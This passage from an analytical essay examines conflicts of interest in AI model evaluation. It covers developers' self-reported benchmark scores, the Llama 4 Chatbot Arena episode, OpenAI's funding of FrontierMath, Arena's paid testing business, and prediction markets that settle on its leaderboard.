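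Disclosure can also make the advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have revealed a conflict, while the people they advise don't discount the advice enough. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) repeated the test with 97 pairs of people. The adviser saw a grid with 409 filled dots, and the other person had to estimate the total after seeing only a small corner of it. Advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Without disclosure, their advice was 29 dots too high on average, and their partners' estimates were 14 too high. When advisers had to disclose the conflict, their advice was 92 dots too high and the estimates were 100 too high.

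Another experiment, described by Loewenstein and colleagues, offered people a choice between two lotteries, one clearly better than the other. When a conflicted adviser recommended the worse one, 52 percent followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict and 81 percent if the adviser had revealed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable about seeming to accuse the adviser of bad faith by rejecting it. The effect weakened when they could choose in private or learned about the conflict from someone else. An investor reading an audit opinion doesn't face this pressure, so the result probably matters more for doctors and financial advisers than for auditors.

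Field evidence shows milder effects. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a study of British health professionals' declarations of interest, reports an American trial in which patients received letters about their doctors' financial conflicts. Overall, the patients' trust did not change, though about a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

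Some experiments find that disclosing conflicts of interest protects people. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. That objection applies strongly to auditors if most of their bias is unintentional.

Disclosure works better when the adviser can avoid the conflict. In a second dot experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between a payment that rewarded overestimates and one that rewarded accuracy. Without disclosure, 63 percent took the conflicted payment. When advisers had to reveal their choice, 33 percent took it, and the share of partners who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 percent. In a further experiment with 248 advisers, all alumni of an American university, 39 percent accepted the conflict without disclosure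 and 16 percent with it.

Publishing auditors' fees is more likely to reduce conflicts of interest from consulting than from the audit itself, because a firm can stop selling consulting to the companies it audits but can't refuse the audit fee without giving up the audit. American experience doesn't settle whether disclosure works. In 1978 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose their auditors' non-audit services once the fees for them reached 3 percent of the audit fees. It dropped the rule in 1982, saying it was of too little use to investors. Moore and colleagues point out that the disclosure rule of 2000 did not prevent the Enron and WorldCom scandals. But Enron collapsed about a year after the SEC adopted that rule, and much of its false accounting predated the rule, so the rule had little chance to prevent the Enron scandal.

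## AI developers that score their own models

The first scores published for a new AI model usually come from the developer that built it and wants to sell it, whereas a company's auditor at least belongs to another firm. The developer decides which tests to report, how to run them, which version of the model to test and which results to publish. It can make all four choices in good faith and still publish a score that is too high.

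### Which tests

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent appeared in a single release. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Developers also described the same benchmark as testing different abilities, sometimes within one company.

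There can be good reasons for this variety. Old tests become too easy, and a model that makes videos needs different tests from one that writes code. The study covers only announcements, not system cards, the longer documents in which developers report a model's tests and risks. It also can't show which tests a developer ran but left out. It establishes that developers have a lot of discretion, but not how often they use it to make a model look better.

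### How to run them

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, and most large AI developers reported their scores on it for a long time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, compares how they ran it. Its author had earlier written OpenAI's account of the benchmark's faults.

| Release | Tasks | Trials averaged | Other conditions |
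|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | not given | command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
| Claude 4 | 500 | not given | no planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | apparently 500 | 5 | apparently as for Claude 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | 25 | reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | not given | 5 | maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini | 477 | 4 | often not given |
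| Gemini 3 (Google) | apparently 500 | 10 | command-line, file and submission tools |

Leaving out 23 of 500 tasks can change a model's score by more than the gap that often separates rival models. A model that solves 70 percent of 477 tasks has solved 334. Its score on the full set would be 66.8 percent if it failed all 23 of the others and 71.4 percent if it solved them all.

The number of trials is less of a concern. An average over 25 trials varies less than an average over five, but its expected value is the same if the developer fixes the number beforehand. The post describes a hypothetical hectic launch week in which three of ten planned trials turn out to be invalid and the company reports five. Somebody then has to choose five of the seven valid trials, and dropping the two worst would raise the average by about 0.4 standard deviations of a single trial's score.

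In majority voting, the model answers each question several times and the test counts only its most common answer. A model that gives the right answer to a question 60 percent of the time, and the same wrong answer otherwise, would score about 71 percent with eight votes and about 95 percent with 64. According to the post, OpenAI used 64 votes on AIME for its o1 model and eight for the later o3. If anything, that change made the newer model look worse, so changes of set-up do not always favour the company that makes them. By GPT-5, OpenAI had apparently dropped the voting and added tools, with a footnote warning against comparing scores with and without tools.

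Even the marking rules can change a score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A." When it began to accept them, the overall score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Artificial Analysis had not built the model, but a developer choosing the marking rules for its own model would have an obvious reason to prefer those that gave it a higher score.

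### Which model: Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model than Scout, in April 2025. At the time, a different version of Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

The version on the leaderboard wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, which voters tend to like. It fell from second to fifth after a statistical correction for style, so style explains only part of the gap. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

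Meta disclosed in its launch text, which Willison also quotes, that Maverick's 1417 points came from "an experimental chat version." A careful reader could have noticed this, but could not have known from it that the ordinary version would rank thirty places lower.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a different charge, that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his remark is weak evidence about the other benchmarks. It isn't needed for Chatbot Arena, because the two versions' results are public.

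### Which results: the best of several

Picking the best of several private versions inflates a score in the same way as repeating one test and reporting the best run, even if all the versions are equally good. On Chatbot Arena, the number of points gained depends on the noise in a single score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured this by submitting the same model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of about 21 points either way. If those are 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points. LMArena's own estimate of the gain from private testing, 11 points for the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes, implies a standard deviation of about 5. For normally distributed noise, the expected gains are:

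| Versions tested | Top score above the true one, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 11 | In points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings. A model with a lead of d points should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its contests against the other model. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the votes, a difference no user would notice. But the board is crowded, and the 17 points between the two identical copies were enough to put four other models between them.

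In practice the versions differ in quality too, and choosing the best of them is then partly a real improvement. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, τ the standard deviation of true quality among the versions, and c the figure from the second column. The winner's score exceeds the average version's true quality by c√(σ² + τ²), and the part due to luck is

cσ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With 27 versions and both standard deviations at 11 points, the winner scores about 31 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck, and the other half is real, at least in the sense that Arena's voters prefer the winner.

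### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private tests, they also crawled about 5,800 contests on the site between January and March 2025. In that period they counted 27 private versions from Meta, all shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate board for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories.

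The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena knows whether Meta released the highest scorer of the 27 models or how much choosing among them raised its score.

Arena also showed some developers' models to voters far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 percent. Developers whose models appear in more contests get more user questions to learn from. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7 percent. By its count, Arena had also practically stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

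In one experiment, raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They also say the study began when they thought Arena was neglecting one of their models. That gives them a stake of their own, though most of their counts rest on data that others can check.

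### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the paper almost line by line. Some of its objections hold up better than others.

LMArena's best objection concerns a simulation. According to a summary in the paper, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but according to the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions never lowers the expected top score. LMArena points out that the authors simply chose how widely the simulated versions varied, so neither number describes the real site.

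The two scores for the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error, as LMArena points out in reply, but a developer that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that error.

LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9 percent of the leaderboard's activity, and that the paper had wrongly reported 8.8 percent. The paper's figure of about 9 percent covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7 percent for open-weight models gives 38.6 percent, so the two sides nearly agree on the total share of open models.

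LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions. This suggests that the old policy did not say so, and small laboratories may not have known they could.

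LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so a gain there need not carry over to human voters. The paper responds that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's. That correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena conversations. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps a model on a similar test, but the size of the gain on the real leaderboard is unknown.

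The most important disagreement is about whether the bias from picking the best score lasts. LMArena argues that it shrinks towards zero as fresh votes arrive, which is correct in the long run. But if LMArena pools old votes with new ones, a model that enters with 3,000 votes and a lucky 11-point advantage still has 6.6 points of it after 2,000 fresh votes, by which time the developer has already had its launch-day publicity.

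### Arena's rules now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, still lets developers test several versions of an unreleased model, "subject to our system's constraints," and sets no limit on the number. Arena shares the results only with the developer, who may withdraw a model before the test is finished. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which is undated but apparently newer, keeps these terms. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

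Arena has also changed its rules so that once it starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. If a developer tested a model anonymously first, Arena labels its score preliminary until "enough" fresh votes have come in after the release. LMArena had originally proposed to do this only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers more models but sets no number of votes.

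The Llama 4 episode also seems to have influenced Arena's rules. A developer that wants an early Arena score for a model must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it has tested the public version.

Outsiders may get less data for checking the results than they once expected. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now superseded, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. The current version commits the company to publishing "a fraction of the data." Arena, which also earns money from developers, still gives them conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

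### FrontierMath

A developer can also gain an advantage before a test by paying for the questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the previous best was 2.0 percent.

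OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

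That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing problems by email, believing that this kept the problems from AI companies. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch has also stated that it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was allowed to say that the sponsor was an AI company but not which one, in which case it could have warned every contributor but did not.

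Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, though the agreement was verbal. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the company had used its access while training o3. But an OpenAI researcher said publicly that the problems had played no part in developing the model, and no evidence has emerged that they did.

A company can also use a test without training on it. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company that has the problems can run them on many small models and half-finished versions, and keep whatever raises the score. Other companies had to wait for Epoch to test them. This would be the best-of-N gain again, with as many attempts as the company could run, and the verbal agreement as Besiroglu described it did not rule it out.

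Epoch's lead mathematician said he thought the o3 score was legitimate and that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about such results. He may well be right about the score, but his claim about incentives is hard to accept because OpenAI used the score to promote o3. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested o3 on a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen. That set was still unfinished a month after the announcement.

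The planned holdout consisted of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It can expose only gross cheating. If a model truly solves a quarter of all such problems, its scores on 250 problems with visible solutions and 50 with hidden ones will differ by chance with a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points, so only a gap of at least about 13 points would stand out. OpenAI could also, in principle, have paid mathematicians to solve the 50 questions.

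For a later, harder set of problems, Epoch AI withheld some of the questions too. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 test problems, with solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20. This separates OpenAI from the test more cleanly, but 20 problems are very few. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 in one run. At that rate it would solve two or three of the withheld problems, which would reveal little about whether it had an unfair advantage on the other 28.

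### Tests that reward real improvement

Keeping questions secret can do more than prevent memorisation. Truong, Wang and colleagues ask in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026) how an evaluator should design a test if the developer will do whatever raises its score.

Suppose users need mathematics, law and Swahili equally, and the developer has a limited training budget, so the squares of the model's skill levels must add up to 1. If the evaluator announces a mathematics test, the developer spends the whole budget on mathematics and the model reaches levels of 1, 0 and 0, for an average usefulness of 0.33. If the evaluator will instead draw one skill at random, and the developer thinks all three are equally likely, it does best by training each to 0.58, which raises the average to 0.58.

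The developer would train this way even if the evaluator had no Swahili questions at all, as long as the developer didn't know that. An evaluator who knows less than the developer can therefore get broader training by revealing less. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on what users lose compared with the best possible model:

loss ≤ 4B × TV.

B is the largest possible difference between two models on any single task. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's guess about the test is from what users need. The loss is zero if the developer guesses that the test will match users' needs, but the guarantee is weak if it guesses that the test contains only mathematics.

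Secrecy becomes less effective over time because the developer learns something about the next test from every published result that names its tasks. In the model, after m tasks have been revealed from a universe of F possible ones, the limit on the loss grows to 4B × m/(m + F). With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed in each round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows this growth, but a shorter test gives a noisier score, which makes it more profitable to submit many versions and publish the best. The model leaves out this effect of noise.

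The remedy is for the evaluator to keep looking for gaps, for example through users' complaints, and to add tasks that fill them. In simulations with 400 questions from an existing benchmark, the loss rose at first and then fell when the evaluator did this, but kept growing when the evaluator didn't. The worst combination was to publish every task and update rarely, which the authors say is how many benchmarks work by default.

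These results depend on developers' beliefs about a test, which are hard to observe. The theory also assumes an evaluator who wants models to serve users well. A developer that runs the test itself knows which tasks it will draw, so random task selection gives it no reason to train more broadly.

### Do developers know their models best?

Developers test their own models to produce many of the results in system cards, and they have a serious argument for doing so. They can test unfinished versions months before anyone else sees them, they know what they trained a model to do, and they often have private tests that outsiders lack. Truong and colleagues base their theory on the assumption that the evaluator may know less than the developer. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* also accepts part of the argument, noting that developers train models to work with particular tools. An outsider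 who uses other tools may get a score that is too low.

All this supports letting developers run tests, but not letting them alone decide which results the public sees. The factories in Gujarat also knew their chimneys better than any visiting engineer. The LessWrong post suggests that a developer send its model to an outside body at least a week before release. That body would run it once with the company's tools and once with a standard set-up, and publish both scores. Companies could also give the same body their private tests to run on rival models, without publishing the questions. The post notes that checking whether the public later gets the same model is "itself a nontrivial problem."

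## Leaderboards paid by the developers they rank, and bets that settle on them

Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, has no AI models of its own to promote. But since September 2025 it has sold testing to the developers it ranks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Outsiders also bet millions of dollars a month on which company or model will top the leaderboard.

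### From votes to a ranking

Arena reveals the names of the two competing models after a visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and the company turns them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each competing model gets one score, and the scores are set to make the recorded votes as likely as possible.

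If model A beats B in 60 percent of their contests, and B beats C in 60 percent of theirs, each win rate amounts to odds of 1.5 to 1, or about 70 points on Arena's chess-style scale. The method therefore puts A about 141 points above C and predicts that A will win 69 percent of contests between them, even if the two have never been compared directly. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without pairing each with every other.

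Every score has a margin of error. In a sample ranking published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's code for calculating scores, OpenAI's o3 scored 1079 and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1075. Their 95 percent intervals overlapped, from 1073 to 1086 for o3 and from 1065 to 1085 for Gemini, so the votes could not show which model people preferred.

### What Arena sells

Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, gives developers and other companies a detailed analysis of how models perform with the site's users. The research firm Sacra reports that customers pay based on the number of contests, votes and prompts they use. The service reached $30 million in annualized revenue by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. These figures extend recent sales to a full year, but Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that the revenue does not come from subscriptions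 that renew.

Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026, as Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In October they put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Preqin's company profile, *Arena*, lists Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, so some of Arena's owners also gain when a company on the leaderboard does well.

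The October valuation was 31 times the June revenue. At that ratio, a developer that spends $3 million a year with Arena accounts for $93 million of the company's value, which gives Arena a strong reason to keep the developer happy.

Arena's fee rises with the amount of testing, not with how well a customer's model scores. If Arena charges for private tests by the vote, a developer that tries 20 versions of a model pays about 20 times as much as one that tries a single version. Arena would then have a reason not to limit the number of versions, even though testing many of them lets a developer pick one that scored well by luck.

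### Where a commercial interest could reach the ranking

Arena makes several decisions between a visitor's vote and the published ranking. The safeguards below come from its policy and FAQ.

| Decision | Arena's stated safeguard | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| How often each model appears | Usually equal chances, with a correction in the calculation when they differ | Partly, by collecting contests from the site, as Singh and colleagues did |
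| Which votes count | Only votes cast before the names appear | No, because Arena publishes only some of the votes |
| How votes become scores | Published code, and a public log of changes to the method | Yes for the code, roughly for the scores |
| When a new model joins the ranking | At least 1,000 votes and a stable score | Partly, because Arena judges when a score is stable |
| Which private versions developers test | The score stays preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release | No, because only the developer sees the private scores |
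| Which models leave the contests | A public list of retired models | Partly, by comparing the list with the contests |

Outsiders can detect only large errors in the leaderboard from the data Arena releases, although Arena says that anyone can use the data to audit it. If Arena released a random tenth of the votes, an outsider's margins of error would be about 3.2 times as wide as Arena's, so a margin of 6.5 points would become about 21. A tilt of 10 points in favour of one customer could then decide who comes first and be too small to detect in the sample. Arena also chooses which votes to release, so outsiders cannot see the votes it leaves out.

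The correction for unequal sampling works better. If the site shows one model four times as often as another, the correction can remove the effect on the average score, though the first model's margin of error will be about half as wide as the second's. The first model's developer still has the advantage of four times as many conversations to learn from.

Arena's policy now gives less detail on this point. In April 2026, Arena gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of its adjustments. The current policy mentions adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" without the example. Arena also said in April that a developer could choose a public model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question). A developer could use this prompt to ask for the long, heavily formatted answers that voters tend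 to like. The current policy omits that sentence and doesn't specify whether developers may still choose the prompt.

None of this is evidence that Arena has sold a customer a better score. The published safeguards can expose crude fraud in the calculation, but they protect much less against favouritism in sampling, timing or private testing.

### Other companies that rank models

Artificial Analysis, the firm that raised Llama 4 Scout's score by changing its marking rules, runs a set of tests itself instead of using a crowd of voters, and combines the results into an index. It also sells testing to AI companies, some of which are Arena's customers too, but it has more discretion than Arena over what it measures. Suppose one model scores 90 in coding and 70 in science, and a rival scores 70 and 90. They tie if the two subjects count equally. If coding counts for 60 percent, the first model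 leads by 82 to 78 on the same test results.

The choice of tests also affects what developers build. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Lambert argues that the industry has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests. If he is right, developers will work towards whatever a popular index measures, and a firm that sells to them will find it hard to choose the tests without considering who would win.

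Companies that sell training data have a closer tie to the models they rank. Scale AI sells data to developers and publishes a leaderboard called SEAL, which uses private questions. In June 2025, Meta, whose models SEAL ranks, bought 49 percent of the company. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that such leaderboards can favour the company's customers even if it never gives them the test questions. People who write training answers in a certain style may prefer that style when they judge a test.

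The researchers simulated this with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standing in for the staff of two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set. Both new models then answered 805 other questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged the results. Claude chose the model trained on Claude's answers 60.9 percent of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 49.3 percent of the time. On a chess-style rating scale, that model was 81 points ahead when Claude judged and 7 points behind when GPT-4o did.

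A gap that large would matter on any leaderboard, but the experiment cannot show how much each judge favoured its own model. Claude may have been biased and GPT-4o fair, or both may have been biased and the Claude-trained model somewhat better. A data company also employs many people with different tastes, so their judgments would probably share a preference less strongly than repeated answers from one AI model do.

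Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, which sell human feedback for training. The conversations Arena shares with developers serve much the same purpose as that feedback.

### Does selling to rivals keep a scorer honest?

A company that sells to many competing developers has a reason to treat them alike. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that Arena's business depends on developers believing its ranking is hard to buy, because any suspicion that it favors paying customers would make the ranking they pay for less credible.

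Suppose ten developers each pay Arena $10 million a year, and one threatens to leave unless Arena ranks its model higher. If Arena refuses, it keeps $90 million. If it gives in, it keeps $100 million, unless the others find out and everyone leaves. Giving in pays only if the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. A scorer with one customer would have much less reason to refuse, because it would have no other customers to lose.

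This restraint depends on someone discovering the favour, and outsiders do not see the votes or private scores they would need to detect a small one. It also works only when one customer gains and another loses. A rule that helps every large developer and hurts small ones, such as unlimited private testing, will not drive away any large customer. Singh and colleagues found Meta and Google using private testing heavily, but found no academic laboratories using it. Inflated scores also harm the ranking's readers, who pay Arena nothing.

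Dissatisfied developers have few alternatives. Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public votes, closed in March 2026. The lack of competition protects Arena from a single customer's threat to leave, but also helps it survive a scandal. In April 2025, the Llama 4 affair and the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* brought Arena bad publicity. Arena tightened some rules, and within 14 months its sales were running at $100 million a year. This suggests that damage to its reputation alone is not a severe threat, but the evidence is modest because the paper accused Arena of offering unequal terms, not of selling scores, and Arena did respond.

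Credit-rating agencies also sold to many rivals and had built their reputations over decades, yet they seem to have favoured issuers who brought them more business. Arena's scores are easier to check, because other firms can test a new AI model within days, whereas a bond may take years to default. A model that came first on Arena and tenth everywhere else would attract attention. Concern for its reputation therefore probably deters Arena from openly favouring one developer, but it does little to stop Arena from adopting rules that suit all its largest customers.

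### Betting on the top model

Binary options have returned, and some now settle on Arena's ranking. Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, lets traders bet on which model will rank first on a given date. Polymarket, a larger rival whose main site operates outside the United States, lets them bet on which company will own that model.

SpotFN computes the score itself, but both venues take it from Arena's text leaderboard at a fixed time. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) sets out their rules for December. DeFi Rate earns money by sending customers to prediction markets, but it takes its trading figures from the venues' own data.

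| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What each contract names | A model | A company |
| Time of the check, December 31, 2026 | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Column used | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| If models tie | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies |
| Total volume, August 2025 to October 2026 | About $12 million | About $202 million |

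The totals are not quite comparable. Kalshi's figures count every contract at its full $1 value, even if the buyer paid 5 cents, and count it again each time somebody resells it, so people risked much less than these sums. Polymarket's busiest month was December 2025, with $36.3 million. In October 2026, Polymarket handled $4.2 million and Kalshi handled about $97,000.

Ranking models by score or by "Rank (UB)" with score as the tiebreaker gives the same leader unless two scores are exactly equal. A model's "Rank (UB)" is one plus the number of models ahead of it by more than the margins of error, so several models can share first place. The model with the highest score is always among them, and the score breaks the tie. Polymarket made a similar change in spring 2026. Its April contract, which Struct reproduces, ranked models by score, while Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* shows a later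 contract that used rank first and score second.

Kalshi and Polymarket also settle differently because of coverage and timing. In July, September and October 2026, every model that Kalshi had listed lost, while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic in July and September and on Google in October. A model that takes the lead at 11 a.m. on the last day of the month can also win on Polymarket after its Kalshi contract has lost.

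Both venues use the ranking without Arena's correction for style, which moved the experimental Llama 4 model down three places. Bettors therefore rely on the version that a developer can influence more easily through the length and formatting of a model's responses.

### Who could change the result or know it early

Arena's staff can see votes and private scores before the public does, and they decide when a new model has enough votes to join the ranking. Suppose a model that would take first place is ready on December 30. Whether staff add it that day or wait until January 1 would determine which contract pays, even if nobody altered a vote. An employee with a few thousand dollars in contracts could have more at stake in that date than a company of Arena's size.

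Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* bars trading by employees of the body that supplies a contract's result, anyone with material non-public information about the contract, and anyone able to influence its outcome. *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*, a page from the crypto wallet Solflare, shows the first two bans on a contract that settles on Arena. One set of Kalshi's terms names the source as LMSYS, the research group Arena grew out of, but the ban on inside information would still cover Arena's staff.

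Polymarket's April contract text contains no such ban, so a restriction would have to come from the site's general rules or the law. Arena's policy and FAQ do not mention betting.

Developers know when they will release a model and how it scored in private tests. On November 24, 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 1.45 percent chance that Anthropic would lead the ranking at the end of the month. An employee who knew that a much stronger Anthropic model was about to enter the ranking could have bought nearly 69,000 contracts for $1,000 at that price, and received about $69,000 if the model came first, though an order that large would have pushed up the price.

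Kalshi's ban on trading on inside information would cover this employee. American law is narrower. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that CFTC Rule 180.1 forbids trading on material non-public information only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who bets on an employer's secret may breach that duty. A developer that bets on its own release date is using its own information, so the rule may not apply unless the developer also misleads the market or breaks a promise to Arena.

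Misleading the market is a separate offence. The CFTC took action against former congressman George Santos over a contract tied to the State of the Union address. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*, the agency found that he had made misleading statements about his travel plans in order to move the price in favour of whatever position he held. An AI executive who bought contracts and then hinted at a false release date would risk a similar case.

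Organised voters could also try to change the ranking. On November 24, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led its Gemini 4 Argon by 11 points. Against equally rated opponents, Argon would need to win about 1.6 percentage points more of its contests to catch up. If it had 5,000 votes, about 165 extra wins would be enough. But voters cannot choose which models appear. If Argon appeared in one contest in 50, they would have to go through more than 8,000 contests to provide those wins, and recognise Argon's answers without seeing its name. They could reduce the work by also voting against Carbon.

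The reward for manipulation would depend on the betting market. Google owns both Carbon and Argon, so replacing one with the other would change which Kalshi contract paid but not Polymarket's result. Kalshi's October volume was probably too small to justify much effort. Polymarket offered more money, but a manipulator there would have to move one company past another on the leaderboard.

Under Kalshi's terms, revisions to the ranking after a contract expires do not count, so if Arena removed fraudulent votes the next day, the manipulator would still have won the bet. Other Kalshi contracts pay if a company has the top model on any day before a given date, so a false lead would need to last only a day.

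Kalshi's ban on trading by people who can influence the outcome is hard to apply to Arena voters. Anyone can vote on Arena, so a literal reading would exclude every user, although one vote has almost no effect. A sensible reading would cover people who coordinate votes, but to enforce that, Kalshi would have to connect accounts on its exchange with visitors to another company's website.

Nobody has publicly documented anyone manipulating Arena's ranking to win a bet, but there have been suspicious bets on AI releases. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts together made more than $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before that deadline. The bettors may have been insiders, or they may have guessed well. More technology companies now make clear that their rules against trading on confidential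 information cover prediction markets.

### Employees accused of betting on unpublished results

The clearest case so far involves a different ranking, Google's annual list of the people its users searched for most. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The complaint alleges that he looked up the data in an internal tool marked "Google Confidential", then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4, 2025. He made about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

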